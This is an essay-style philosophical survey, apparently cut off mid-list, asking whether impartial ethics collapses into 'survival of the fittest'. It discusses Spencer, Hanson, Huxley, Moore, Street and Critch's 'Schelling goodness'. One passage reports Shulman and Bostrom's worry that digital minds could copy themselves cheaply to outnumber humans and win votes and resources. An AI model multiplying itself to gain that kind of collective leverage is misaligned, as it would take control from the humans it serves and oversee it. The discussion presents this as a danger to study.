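# Whether an impartial value system can avoid collapsing into survival of the fittest

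## The worry and the terms it is stated in

An impartial value system is a standard of better and worse under which the ranking of outcomes doesn't change when the individuals involved swap identities. The best-known example is utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being, no matter whose well-being it is. Philosophers disagree about how far such a standard should govern ordinary life, in which most people look after their own children and friends first. But in modern moral thought, impartiality of some kind is generally considered a requirement of morality, and often a basic part of it.

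A value system that names no particular beings has to pick out the ones it covers by a description, such as "anything that can feel pain" or "anything that has preferences". History determines which beings fit the description and how many of them exist, and much of history is competition. Some kinds of being multiply faster than others, or take what the others need. If the beings that multiply fastest come to supply nearly everything the system counts, its recommendations may end up matching whatever they happen to want. The worry is that an ethic meant to favour nobody would gradually come to favour whoever wins, and so endorse the survival of the fittest.

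Whether it does depends a good deal on the meaning of the words, and "impartial" is itself less clear than it looks.

### Impartiality

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) sets out in detail a definition by the philosopher Bernard Gert. A person is impartial in a certain respect, towards a certain group, if their actions in that respect are not affected by which members of the group benefit or suffer harm. A professor with five children who also sits on a hiring committee may be impartial among her children in the care she gives them, and among the candidates in her vote. Merit ought to decide her vote, but not how she cares for her children. It makes little sense to ask whether she is impartial without specifying towards whom and in what respect.

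The same idea gives a test for whether a value system is impartial. Under an impartial standard, an outcome in which Ann has a well-being of 5 and Ben has 2 is exactly as good as one in which Ann has 2 and Ben has 5. More generally, if an outcome is a list of well-being levels (u₁, u₂, …, uₙ), one for each individual, then every reordering of the list must be exactly as good as the original. Reordering changes who holds each position, but not the positions themselves or any wealth, power or talent that belongs to them.

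This is a weak requirement. A standard can add up the levels, look only at the worst-off individual, or look only at the best-off, and it still passes, because none of these depends on which level is whose. The encyclopedia entry gives the example of a killer who chooses victims for their resemblance to a celebrity. The killer may be impartial about the victims' jobs and religious beliefs, but it would be absurd to call this moral impartiality. Another of its examples is an elitist who believes that the powerful have rights which common people lack, and who expects anyone judging from a common point of view to agree. The swap test does not exclude this elitist, so long as the privileges belong to whoever holds power, which is a general description, and are not reserved for a particular family.

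Even a humane theory can give great weight to a trait that some people have and others lack. In 1793 the philosopher William Godwin imagined a fire from which a rescuer can save either Archbishop Fenelon or a chambermaid. Godwin would save Fenelon, whose writings would benefit thousands of readers, even if the chambermaid were his own wife or mother. The verdict is impartial, since the chambermaid would have the better claim if she were the one about to write the books. But it depends entirely on usefulness, which people compete over and have in unequal amounts.

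Most people who ask for moral impartiality want equal concern, which goes beyond the swap test. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, thought it self-evident that, from "the point of view … of the Universe", the good of any one individual matters no more than the good of any other. Equal concern rules out the elitist, but it does not settle how many individuals there will be. The swap test doesn't settle this either, because reordering a list of names doesn't make it longer. A standard can therefore treat everyone alike at every moment and still give opposite verdicts before and after the population changes, and much of the worry depends on this.

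### Agent-neutral reasons

Impartiality is a property of standards and of the people who apply them. A neighbouring term, "agent-neutral", applies to reasons for acting. Thomas Nagel defined it in 1986, in a passage that appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*: a reason is agent-neutral if its general form contains no essential reference to the person who has it, and agent-relative if it does contain one. Suppose that phoning a friend would cheer her up. If the reason to phone is simply that the call will make someone happy, the reason is agent-neutral, and there would be just as much reason to phone a stranger who would enjoy the call equally. If it matters that she is the caller's own friend, the reason is agent-relative. Nagel's earlier work of 1970 supplies a way to write the two principles out, with p for the person acting and A for the act:

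- Any person p has a reason to do A whenever A would bring somebody happiness.
- Any person p has a reason to do A whenever A would bring happiness to a friend of p.

The two principles differ only in that the condition after "whenever" mentions p in the second. Derek Parfit, who introduced the terms, called a theory agent-neutral if it gives everybody the same aims and agent-relative if it gives different people different aims. Utilitarianism is agent-neutral on either explanation, while egoism, the view that each person should promote his or her own welfare, is agent-relative.

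Impartiality and agent-neutrality are different properties, and neither guarantees the other. Egoism refers to no particular person and applies the same principle to everybody, but it gives each person a different aim. Rule consequentialism, on which people should follow the rules that would do the most good if everyone adopted them, counts all interests equally in choosing the rules, but then gives each person the aim of keeping those rules personally. If everyone in France had a reason to do whatever would please Napoleon, that reason would be agent-neutral, since it refers to Napoleon and not to the person acting, but it would not be impartial. The value systems at issue here have both properties, so they refer to no particular person and give everybody the same aims.

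The worry applies to agent-neutral aims too. A creature that wants copies of itself has an agent-relative aim, while one that wants more creatures of its type, whoever makes them, has an agent-neutral aim and may spread just as fast. We therefore can't tell whether competition produced an aim by checking whether the aim refers to the creature that holds it.

### Two meanings of "without reference to persons"

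People sometimes describe an impartial standard as one that judges without reference to persons. This can mean that the standard names no particular individual, which is the property the swap test checks for. It can also mean that what matters is the amount of something, such as pleasure or biological diversity, and that persons matter only as places where it occurs or as means of producing it.

A case from the philosopher John Taurek shows how much these differ. A lifeguard can save one drowning person or five others, but not all six. Most consequentialists, who judge acts by the value of their consequences, think it obvious that the lifeguard should save the five. Taurek denied that the goods of separate people add up to any overall good, and argued that automatically saving the five fails to show the one the same respect. He thought the lifeguard should flip a coin, which gives each of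 the six an even chance. His advice is impartial in the first sense, because it refers to nobody by name and stays the same if any of the swimmers change places, yet it treats each separate person as a unit of the greatest importance. John Rawls's complaint that some theories ignore the distinction between persons belongs to the same family, as do theories of individual rights.

Values at the other end do not concern persons. *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* (Tomasik, 2006) mentions deep ecologists, who may want nature left untouched even if no human is around to observe it. Someone who took untouched nature as the only good would have a standard that does not refer to persons in either sense.

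The ambiguity matters because it makes two different complaints look like one. The first is that an impartial theory would justify replacing all existing people with better containers of pleasure. That complaint applies only to theories of the second sort, which treat people as containers. The complaint about survival of the fittest requires only that the theory name no individuals. It is strongest against some of the theories that take individuals seriously as units, because those theories count individuals, and competition can change the count. For example, a million new creatures who dislike wilderness may greatly change what is good if every creature's wishes count equally, but not if untouched wilderness is the only thing of value.

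### Fitness

Fitness here means the rate at which a type of agent, practice or value persists and spreads compared with its rivals. *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin 1970), by the biologist Richard Lewontin, gives the standard account of when differences in fitness produce evolution. It reduces Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals differ from one another (variation), different types survive and reproduce at different rates (differential reproduction), and offspring resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations (inheritance). While all three hold, the population will change. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith 2007) calls this perhaps the most commonly cited version of the argument and finds much the same core in the others.

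Two features of Lewontin's account make it useful outside biology. First, it allows any mechanism of inheritance, including cultural inheritance, so religions and business practices can evolve too. Second, and more surprisingly, it does not require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria in a flask with more broth than they can use undergo natural selection if one divides faster than the other. The slower strain may also be growing quickly, but its share of the population shrinks.

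The phrase "survival of the fittest" comes from Herbert Spencer, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* explains a famous objection to it. If "fittest" just means "leaves the most offspring", the claim that the fittest leave the most offspring is merely true by definition. Many philosophers of biology answer that fitness is a probabilistic disposition, comparable to fragility. An organism can be fit and leave no young through bad luck, just as a fragile glass may never break. The relevant disposition still has to be specified carefully. A line that leaves two offspring every year will outgrow a line that alternates between one and three. Both average two, but over two years the first multiplies by four and the second only by three. Claims about who wins in the long run are therefore about chances in a given environment and growth that compounds.

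Claims about fitness are not claims about merit. Pepper observed in *Survival Value* that the word "fittest" clearly had the form of a value term, which is no doubt part of the appeal of "survival of the fittest". But Lewontin counted the growth of a tumour as natural selection among cells. Some cell lines escape the body's normal controls, divide rapidly and crowd out the healthy tissue. The cancer cells are then the fittest in that body for as long as it lives.

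### The argument in four steps

With these terms in place, the worry becomes an argument:

1. The value system names no individuals.
2. So its weight goes to whatever fits a general description.
3. Competition decides, in the long run, what fits that description.
4. So the system's verdicts follow the winners of competition.

The first premise is true of any impartial system by definition. The second follows from the first for any system that gives weight to anything, and it poses little problem on its own. Much depends on what the description is, because "can feel pain", "has preferences" and "holds power" are all general, but competition affects each one differently.

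The third premise is an empirical claim that holds where Lewontin's three conditions hold and nothing else interferes. Chance often interferes, and deliberate restraint sometimes does, so "decides" is stronger than biological evidence alone supports. "Strongly influences" would be safer. This change would weaken the argument, but it would still be troubling if moral verdicts usually followed the winners.

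The main problem is the step from the third premise to the conclusion. Competition may determine which beings fit the description without determining what is good for them or good in general. If a standard has fixed content, such as "pain is bad", competition can change how much pain there is and which creatures feel it, and therefore which acts would relieve the most, but it cannot make pain good. By this standard, a world full of victorious creatures in agony is terrible. The conclusion follows much more easily if what is good depends on what the beings covered by the system want, because a change in who exists can then change which outcome counts as better.

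### The gardeners and the replicators

Imagine a thousand gardeners, who want gardens and keep their numbers constant, and ten replicators, who want only more replicators to exist. The replicators double every generation, so after n generations there are 10 × 2ⁿ of them. This meets all three of Lewontin's conditions because there are two types, they reproduce at different rates, and the offspring of a replicator is a replicator.

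Now suppose one open field can become either a garden or a place to make more replicators. Each gardener prefers the garden, and each replicator prefers the other use. A simple rule gives each option one point for every preference it would satisfy, and the option with more points wins.

| Generation | Gardeners | Replicators | Replicators' share | Use of the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 10 | 1.0% | Garden |
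| 6 | 1,000 | 640 | 39.0% | Garden |
| 7 | 1,000 | 1,280 | 56.1% | Replication |
| 14 | 1,000 | 163,840 | 99.4% | Replication |

The replicators become the majority in the seventh generation, and the verdict reverses only because there are now more of them. The rule is the same as before, and it is impartial in every generation because two individuals could exchange identities without changing the totals. The replicators have not harmed any gardener or persuaded one to change sides, and gardens are as pleasant as before.

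Giving the gardeners' preferences more weight because they are deeper would delay the reversal of the verdict, but not by much. Suppose each gardener's preference gets k points and each replicator's still gets one. The verdict then reverses when 10 × 2ⁿ > 1,000k, or n > log₂(100k). This happens in generation 7 if k is 1, generation 11 if k is 20, and generation 27 if k is a million. A limit on growth would save the garden. If land or energy ran out when there were 900 replicators, the original rule would favour the garden forever. The example therefore depends on the doubling lasting long enough, but with equal weights that takes only seven generations, which is not many for anything that copies itself quickly.

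The result also depends on what the rule counts. If it counts pleasure instead of preferences, and the gardeners enjoy gardens while the replicators feel nothing, the field should be a garden in every generation, because unfeeling replicators add nothing to the total however many there are. But if the replicators enjoy replicating as much as the gardeners enjoy gardening, adding up pleasure gives the same result as adding up preferences.

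Tomasik separates two versions of the preference view. On the first, it is good for a being to have a satisfied preference, so it is good to create new beings who are easy to satisfy, and growth among contented replicators is an improvement. On the second, the content of beings' actual preferences determines what is good, and the right outcome is the "weighted average of the wishes of all existing organisms". New preferences are then no gain, and they may get in the way of satisfying the old ones. In generation 0 nearly all existing wishes favour gardens, so someone who applied the second version with foresight might well try to stop the replicators from doubling at all. The same person arriving in generation 14 would let them take over. Tomasik also points to a circle in deciding whether to count beings who do not exist yet, since the best choice depends on which beings there will be, and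 which beings there will be depends on the choice. How far a better method of counting can repair this is a large, separate question.

### Three kinds of collapse

"Collapsing into survival of the fittest" can describe at least three different failures, and they rely on different parts of the argument.

In a definitional collapse, the theory amounts to the claim that what survives is good because it survives. The Principia Cybernetica Web's *Evolutionary Values*, part of an online philosophical project, openly derives personal and social values from the "maximization of survival or fitness", which it presents as the value implicit in natural selection. Spencer is usually mentioned here too, though what he held needs separate treatment. A definitional collapse relies on the second premise, with survival itself as the general description. The third premise then becomes true more or less by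 definition, and the argument starts to resemble the tautology that critics found in Darwin. In the example, such a theory would favour the ten replicators in generation 0 because of their growth rate, even before they became a majority.

Such a theory does not follow directly from biology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* distinguishes morality in the empirical sense, meaning the moral judgements and feelings people have, from morality in the normative sense, meaning how people ought to live. An account of how a practice spread belongs to the first subject, and any conclusion about the second requires further philosophical argument. Impartiality does not lead to the theory either. "Pain is bad" names no individual and does not mention survival, so it avoids definitional collapse, as does any standard whose content is fixed independently of who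 wins.

Weighting collapse is harder to escape. It occurs when a theory gives weight to whichever agents exist or hold power, so the winners of competition determine what the theory recommends. The gardeners and replicators illustrate this version, which requires both the second and third premises. Fixing the theory's content helps only if the winners do not supply more of whatever the theory counts.

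*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) gives the clearest statement of the problem. It considers conscious computer programs with moral status at least equal to that of humans. These programs could copy themselves quickly and cheaply, soon outnumber humans, and so increase the collective strength of their claims to resources. If each copy had a vote, the side able to pay for the most copies could win elections. Shulman and Bostrom still think that serving these minds could be immensely valuable, but that doing so naively could be disastrous for humanity.

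Weight can also depend on power. Shulman and Bostrom considered setting each party's weight by what it could obtain in a hypothetical bargain, and judged that this comes "perilously close to 'might makes right'". It also gives no guidance to people who want to help the vulnerable whatever their bargaining power. Tomasik similarly objects that weights based on bargaining leverage give nothing to animals, babies or future generations, except where someone powerful cares about them. He rejects that result, but admits that equal weights are also difficult to apply, since it is unclear how to count minds of very different sizes and kinds. The Slate Star Codex post *Cooperation Un-Veiled* (2014) raises this problem for attempts to derive morality from an agreement that even selfish people would sign. A king might reasonably refuse to sign, because he gains by oppressing others and almost nobody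 can oppress him.

The largest group need not be the most powerful. Suppose the gardeners own all the land and weapons. By generation 14, a rule that counts heads favours the replicators by more than 160 to 1, while a rule that follows bargaining power may still favour the gardeners. Because the two rules favour the winners of different competitions, anyone who says that a theory favours the fittest has to specify which competition they mean and whether the theory measures success in it or something else.

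In a practical collapse, the standard stays the same, but the people who hold it lose to competitors and what they value disappears from the world. This requires only the third premise and the assumption that acting on good values is a competitive disadvantage. The conclusion of the four-step argument is false in this case, because the standard's verdicts don't change to favor whoever wins. By generation 14, someone who cares only about pleasure, and knows that the replicators feel none, can still correctly say that the field should be a garden, though there may be nobody able to plant it.

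Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, gives the starkest form of this version. He argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, that we can trust evolution to keep producing good things because it has done so until now. In one of his scenarios, people who exist as computer programs hand over more and more of their mental functions to specialised modules because it is efficient, until a rich and complex society contains no one who is conscious. In another, the workers are conscious, but the fittest way of life is endless drab labour without humour, friendship or play. In both, evolution would gradually eliminate "all forms of being that we care about". Bostrom can describe these outcomes as disasters only because he judges them by a standard that does not depend on survival. He claims only that there is no strong reason to assume they won't happen.

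## Theories that make survival the measure of good

A few writers, unlike Bostrom, openly accept definitional collapse by making survival itself the standard of good. Herbert Spencer is usually the first example given, though he is an awkward one.

### What Spencer held

Spencer (1820–1903) was an English philosopher who tried to explain everything from the formation of planets to the growth of governments as one process of evolution. He had been writing about evolution for years when he coined "survival of the fittest" in 1864, after reading Darwin, who later adopted the phrase. Spencer's American promoter Edward Youmans argued in *Herbert Spencer and the Doctrine of Evolution* that Spencer's doctrine was older and more comprehensive than Darwin's.

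Spencer's doctrine also differed from Darwin's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Spencer thought evolution was heading towards a greater "totality of life", by which he meant richer thought, feeling and action as well as longer life. Darwin's theory has no destination, so a tapeworm, whose ancestors lost their gut, is no less evolved than a human being. Spencer placed permanently peaceful societies at the top of his scale, with members who support themselves and raise children without hindering anyone else, and who help one another.

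In *The Data of Ethics* (1879), Spencer argued that conduct is better the more evolved it is. That claim alone would be close to definitional collapse, but he added that life is worth having only if it brings more pleasant feeling than unpleasant. He thought that optimists and pessimists both accept this test and disagree only about whether life passes it. So he measured good by pleasure and treated evolution as a guide to getting it. He would have had to call highly evolved conduct bad if it made everybody miserable.

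The label "social Darwinism" fits Spencer's views on poverty fairly well, but it gives the wrong idea of his biology and of what he thought good. He opposed state relief for the poor, and in 1851 he defended the hardships of the weak as part of a severe discipline that benefits the species. Yet he approved of private charity, and he condemned wars of conquest, which others defended on Darwinian grounds. The label is also largely a later one. The historian Richard Hofstadter made it popular in 1944, and Philosophy Now's *Darwin Meets Socrates* describes social Darwinism as a trend of thought that people identified and named only in retrospect.

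### Ethical fitnessism

A small Swedish blog, The Inverted Fable of Reality, goes further than Spencer. One of its writers, who posts as Survival Machine, defended its theory, "ethical fitnessism", on the forum LessWrong, in the discussion of *A Darwinian Response to Sam Harris's Moral Landscape Challenge*. Ethical fitnessism is the ethic "whose behaviour tends to be maximized as a consequence of natural selection". Its supporters leave it to science to identify that behaviour. Survival Machine's best guess draws on the biologist Richard Dawkins, who argued that an animal's behaviour tends to maximise the survival of the genes "for" that behaviour. On this view, an act is right for an individual if and only if it maximises the survival, over endless time, of the genes behind their behaviour.

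This is milder in practice than it sounds, because people share most of these genes with one another, which gives a fitnessist reasons to uphold the law and prevent nuclear war. Survival Machine would even die to guarantee the survival of humanity and its successors for millions of years. When a critic asked about a childless woman for whom pregnancy carries a 50% risk of death, Survival Machine answered that she need not attempt it, because she can help her genes survive in other people. Under fitnessism, an alien with no relatives on Earth should stay alive as long as possible.

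Survival Machine gives two arguments for fitnessism. The first is that every other theory defeats itself, because natural selection will eventually remove anyone who acts on one, such as a utilitarian. The second is that creatures practise fitnessism more than any other ethic. But this is true only by definition, because the theory's supporters use "fitnessism" to mean whatever behaviour selection favours. Animals act on habits that spread their ancestors' genes, rather than aiming to spread their own, and those habits may stop spreading genes when the environment changes, as the human taste for sugar shows. Survival Machine accepts that people don't maximise their genetic fitness, and claims only that organisms tend in that direction.

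Another critic objected that if predation is right for predators, then mugging is right for muggers. Survival Machine replied that people who value their own behavioural genes would agree to outlaw mugging, and called this method "fitnessist contractarianism". The critic then asked why fitness is needed if the agreement settles the matter. Survival Machine answered that an agreement based on genes includes future generations and other animals, which an agreement based on the interests of living people leaves out. This answer is weak because people who care about future generations can write that concern into an ordinary agreement.

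Under fitnessism, each individual should preserve a different set of genes, so the theory is agent-relative, like egoism. It refers to no particular individual, but it doesn't give everyone the same ranking of outcomes. Fitnessism, the most open endorsement of survival, is therefore not really the kind of impartial value system that the worry about collapse concerns.

### Hanson's defence of adaptive values

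Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, makes a more careful case in *Neo Social Darwinism*. He argues that people who want to promote a goal long after they die must promote something now that will either last or bring about something else that lasts, and that will tend to promote the goal later. Natural selection is the main account we have of which things last and what they promote, so it can guide these efforts. One common recommendation is to promote the evolution of more people like oneself, since they are the most likely to share the goal. Another option is to found a religion or a long-lived organisation, but Hanson counts this as part of cultural evolution rather than a way around it.

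Since X can be anything, nothing so far implies that survival is good, and Hanson says he is using natural selection only as a means. He adds that people are bad at telling very important means from ultimate ends, so evolving well will "seem a lot like an ultimate end" to those who follow his advice.

It still matters whether someone values survival as a means or as an end. Suppose one of the gardeners in the earlier example follows Hanson's advice and raises many children who love gardens. Later it becomes clear that her family will last longest if its members turn into replicators and forget about gardens. She should refuse if she wanted descendants for the sake of gardens, but accept if evolving well has become her ultimate end. The two attitudes lead to the same choices for a long time, and to different ones once survival requires giving up gardens.

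The title of another post, *Might Makes The Best Right*, sounds like definitional collapse, but there Hanson takes "makes right" to mean "causes more people to believe something is right". He lists five things that do this:

- genes, which supply inclinations such as an aversion to incest
- lore, meaning the morals that people inherit from earlier generations
- crowds, since people copy what is popular and high in status
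- talk, including moral argument and activism
- might, meaning success in war, population growth and economic competition

Hanson thinks might is the main force that makes cultures more adaptive, because winners tend to have adaptive morals and winning spreads those morals. He thinks that talk has grown much stronger in modern times while might and lore have weakened, and that the dominant cultures may be drifting towards decline as a result. So anyone who wants future influence should want more of "might makes right". More wars, famines and pandemics would provide it, but he says they may be worse than the decline itself. If he says this because of the suffering they cause, he is using a standard other than adaptiveness. He has some hope for futarchy, a proposed system in which betting markets select the policies most likely to achieve an agreed goal, such as having a million people living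 in space as early as possible.

A reader complained that Hanson had confused what people think is right with what is right. Hanson replied that he was addressing only the first and taking no stance on moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. This answers the complaint, but it also means the post gives no reason to think the winners' morals are better in any sense except that they spread.

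### The argument from persistence

None of these writers sets out the best case for definitional collapse in full, but one can assemble it from what they say:

1. Values that do not persist will eventually have no one to hold them.
2. Every standard other than persistence is parochial, because it reflects the particular history of the people who hold it.
3. A parochial standard is arbitrary.
4. So persistence is the only standard that is not arbitrary.

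Values that die out will have no holders, but less follows from this than one might expect. A value needs enough holders to survive, not more holders than its rivals have. The thousand gardeners never die out, even when the replicators outnumber them by more than 160 to 1. Somebody also has to decide how long a value must persist, since the universe will not support life forever and so probably no value will last forever. And a value can lose all its supporters without being mistaken. If everyone who minded the suffering of animals died out, the animals would suffer just as much as before.

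The charge that standards of value are parochial is correct about their origins. People believe that pain is bad because of how their species evolved and how their parents raised them, and creatures with another history might care about something else. But the view that persistence is good has a history too, and it appeals mostly to people who have read Darwin. If the charge is about content, it fails, because "pain is bad" mentions no species, place or period.

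Persistence is an incomplete measure of good until someone specifies what should persist. A family that abandons a demanding religion and has more children as a result passes on its genes but not its faith. Rabbits and ants are fitter than lions, as Washington State University (2016) points out in a note on English usage, and a lump of granite can outlast all three. Defenders may sensibly reply that only living things count, or only things with values, but either restriction relies on a judgement about what matters that does not follow from persistence alone.

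The step from "parochial" to "arbitrary" is the weakest. A standard is arbitrary if there is no good reason to prefer it to the alternatives, and how people came to believe in it doesn't settle whether there is one. Most people believe Pythagoras's theorem because of the school they happened to attend, yet the theorem has a proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar view of ethics, in which moral conclusions, like mathematical ones, have their own internal standards of justification. A sceptic can deny that ethics has any such standards. But if there is never a good reason to prefer one standard to another, there is no good reason to prefer persistence, and the argument doesn't explain why persistence should be an exception.

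The fact that nobody can opt out of natural selection isn't enough to make persistence special, as a defender might claim, because gravity is just as inescapable. As a critic of fitnessism remarked in the discussion of *A Darwinian Response to Sam Harris's Moral Landscape Challenge*, one might as well conclude that "virtue consists of proximity to large massive objects".

### Huxley's reply

T. H. Huxley, a biologist and prominent defender of Darwin, gave the classic reply in his 1893 Oxford lecture "Evolution and Ethics". He called the workings of nature as a whole, including the struggle for existence, the "cosmic process", and he accepted that it had produced human beings and their moral feelings. But it had also produced their immoral feelings, and the thief follows nature as much as the philanthropist does. Evolution might explain how both kinds of feeling came about without giving any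 reason to prefer one to the other.

Huxley also warned that "fittest" suggests "best", although which organisms are fittest depends on conditions. If the northern hemisphere cooled enough, he said, the fittest plants might be lichens and microscopic algae. He thought that goodness requires self-restraint and helping others, and aims to make as many people as possible fit to survive. He concluded that ethical progress means fighting the cosmic process, not copying it or fleeing from it. In an introductory essay the following year, he compared society to a walled garden, which goes back to weeds unless someone keeps tending it.

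Spencer asked in a letter what could have produced ethical people, if not the cosmic process. The American philosopher John Dewey objected in 1898 that a gardener uses one part of nature to control another, rather than fighting nature as a whole. Huxley had already conceded in a note that, strictly speaking, ethics is part of evolution. This concession does little to weaken his argument, because if the gardener and the weeds are both natural, being natural is not a reason to favor either.

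The critics had a better point about the struggle for existence, which is not always as savage as Huxley made it sound. Natural selection can favour cooperation, and biologists have since worked out several ways this happens. So selection often favours behaviour that is also moral. But it favours helping others only where the help spreads the helper's genes or habits, and it can favour cruelty for the same reason. Killing "stepchildren" is probably an adaptation in several species. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that even if humans had inherited a similar tendency, this would be no argument for acting on it.

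### Moore's open question

The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore raised a different objection to linking goodness with evolution in *Principia Ethica* (1903). If "good" simply meant "more evolved", the question "This conduct is more evolved, but is it good?" would sound as foolish as "He is a bachelor, but is he unmarried?" to anyone who understood the words. But people who know exactly what "more evolved" means can still wonder about the answer, so Moore concluded that the two expressions do not mean the same. He called the mistake of identifying goodness with some natural property the naturalistic fallacy.

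Moore accused Spencer of using "more evolved" and "better" interchangeably. But Moore also noticed that Spencer appealed to pleasure whenever he needed an argument, and granted that if pleasure always increased with evolution, this would be a valuable discovery for sociology. He separately objected to the appeal to pleasure, because "Is pleasure good?" is also an open question.

In *Neo Social Darwinism*, Hanson says that the naturalistic fallacy is no more a criticism of his view than of any other concrete claim about where moral value lies. He is right that the argument applies equally to pleasure. Most utilitarians today claim that pleasure is in fact what is good, not that "good" means "pleasant". Defenders of survival can make the same kind of claim, and this is their best answer to the objection. Later philosophers added that an open question does not rule out an identity, since people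 could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, even though it is.

These answers protect the survival view from the objection that "good" doesn't mean "survives", but they don't support it. Chemists accepted that water is H₂O because the formula explained how water behaves. Someone who holds that goodness consists in survival would likewise have to show that survival explains why the things we are surest are good are good. A thriving tumour and Bostrom's world of endless drab labour both count against this, because each could survive without being good. Survival Machine says that fitnessism doesn't deduce an "ought" from an "is". If that is right, fitnessism is a moral claim like any other, and the facts of evolution cannot replace moral reasons for it.

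### Predicting the judges

Much of the survival view's appeal probably comes from the thought that if replicators will one day do all the judging, it can seem pointless for gardeners to insist on a verdict that nobody will share. In 1945 Karl Popper called the doctrine that coming might is right "moral futurism", and he thought he had found it in Marx. He objected that a person can predict which side will win and still decide to oppose it.

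A gardener in generation 0 who foresees the replicators' victory has learned what later judges will believe, but not that they will be correct. If the replicators came to believe that seven doublings of ten make a thousand, the right answer would still be 1,280. If ethics, unlike arithmetic, has no correct answers apart from somebody's attitudes, as a defender may object, then the gardener's attitudes are as good a basis for judgement as the replicators', because coming last gives theirs no extra authority.

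Hanson sometimes relies on this kind of prediction himself. In *Neo Social Darwinism*, he argues that an evolutionary analysis doesn't obviously support war or genocide, because aggressors risk retaliation and their victims might have made better allies, but he admits he can't guarantee that it never will. He replies to people whose principles rule out genocide that they may not always follow those principles, and that cultural evolution may outlast the principles. Both points may be true, but they don't make genocide any less wrong in cases where it would help the aggressors survive.

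A more promising defence treats survival as evidence of goodness. Societies with sound physics build better bridges and ships, so sound physics tends to spread, and perhaps sound morals spread in a similar way. Hanno Sauer's *Moral Teleology* (2023) develops a theory of this type, in which certain mechanisms consistently push societies towards moral improvement. Spencer's view had the same structure, with pleasure as the good that evolution was supposed to bring. But anyone who treats survival as evidence of goodness is no longer using it as the measure, because they need some other standard for what counts as an improvement. Survival is also weaker evidence in morals than in physics. A bridge built on bad physics may collapse within a year, whereas slavery lasted for thousands of years in societies that were very successful by the standards of their time.

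### Why evolutionary debunking is a different claim

The philosopher Sharon Street's argument in "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" (2006) is easy to confuse with these theories because it also connects evolution with ethics. Street argued that natural selection has deeply influenced what people value, and asked how moral realists can explain the relation between that influence and the moral truth. If there is no relation, it would be a remarkable coincidence for our moral beliefs to be true. Realists could instead say that selection favoured ancestors who could detect moral truths, but Street thinks this is a worse scientific hypothesis than a simpler one, that certain attitudes, such as caring for one's children, spread because they led to behaviour that helped people survive and reproduce. She concluded that value depends on the attitudes of those who value things. Her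 argument concerns the origin of moral beliefs and whether we can trust them, and it does not imply that survival is good. If anything, it counts against the survival view, since natural selection would have inclined people to think well of survival whether or not survival had any value of its own.

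## Morality as what successful civilizations would agree on

If value depends on the attitudes of those who value things, as Street concluded, there is still the question of whose attitudes count. Two recent proposals include every kind of civilization that might exist, and base morality on what they would all settle on if they were trying to agree. Unlike ethical fitnessism, neither proposal starts from the claim that an act is right if it helps something survive. But only civilizations that last can take part in the agreement, so survival of the fittest may still determine the result, though less obviously.

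### Meeting in Paris

Andrew Critch makes the more cautious proposal in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026). It builds on the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of a focal point (or Schelling point), a solution that people can reach without talking to each other because it stands out and each of them expects the others to notice it.

Suppose two people have agreed to meet in Paris tomorrow during the day, but haven't said where or when. In the first version, one of them has lost her phone and doesn't know whether the other has sent her the details. In the second, the phone network and the internet are down all over Paris, and both people know this, know that the other knows it, and so on, which economists call common knowledge. Critch guesses that most people would pick the Eiffel Tower at noon in both versions, but would feel much more confident in the second, because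 each knows the other is also guessing.

In a third version, ten strangers chosen at random from humanity join in, and everyone tries to go where the largest group will be. This should raise confidence further, since it is often easier to predict what most of a crowd will do than what one person will. If the walk is a nuisance, more confidence also makes more people bother to go, which gives everyone else a better reason to go. But if no place stood out to begin with, nothing would start this feedback, and adding strangers would not help much.

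Which answer stands out depends on who is playing. One of Critch's readers, who had lived in Paris for most of their life, thought first of the square in front of Notre-Dame, the official starting point for French road distances. The same reader put the question to Gemini, Google's language model, which gave the Eiffel Tower in English and Notre-Dame in French.

### From landmarks to morals

Critch turns this game into a way of asking moral questions. For a multiple-choice question Q and a population P, the Schelling version of Q, written S(P,Q), is the question of which answer would be most common in P if each member replied separately and it were common knowledge that everyone was trying to give the most common answer. "Is Asia big?" is slightly puzzling because it doesn't say what to compare Asia with, but anyone asked to match the answer of a large group of people would confidently say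 yes.

S(P,Q) partly refers to itself, since everyone is guessing what the others will guess, so in principle either answer could win. If everyone expected everyone else to say Asia is small, "small" would be the right guess. Something about Q has to make one answer stand out, as the Eiffel Tower does in Paris.

Critch then replaces P with a "cosmically general" population G, which combines all plausible kinds of intelligent civilization. The cosmic version of the question is C(Q) = S(G,Q). The members of G have no landmarks or history in common, but they all come from civilizations that succeeded, so Critch looks for a focal point among the things that help civilizations survive and grow.

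He gives special weight to scale-invariant norms, meaning norms that help at every level of organisation. They benefit individuals within a group, groups within a civilization, and civilizations that deal with one another. Civilizations with such norms tend to have larger populations, so their members make up more of G.

The moral questions are deliberately modest. "Lying is bad" means only that lying counts against a plan that involves it, so a lie can still be justified overall. Respondents can answer only "good" or "bad". Critch does not define these words, and relies on the observation that calling a behaviour good usually encourages it.

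Critch also warns repeatedly that "X is Schelling-good" is a claim about what a population would say in a hypothetical game, not a claim that X is good. People can recognise the winning answer without agreeing with it or acting on it. For example, he grew up around communities where anyone trying to match the others' answers on a survey would have said premarital sex was bad, although most people there were having it.

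### Whether stealing is bad

Critch works through the example of stealing. He defines it as taking resources across the boundary of an agent, or of part of a system that can coordinate with others, without permission and in a way that predictably upsets expectations about who controls what. The definition leaves out predation and parasitism where these are a stable and expected part of life. Members of G must then say whether stealing is good or bad, each knowing that all the others are trying to match. The argument has five steps:

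1. The case for "bad" is easy to make. Anything that has plans and resources needs some of them to stay where they are. This is true of a bacterium, whose chemical pathways must not interfere too much with each other, and of a whole civilization. So most civilizations, weighted by population, probably have some norm against stealing.
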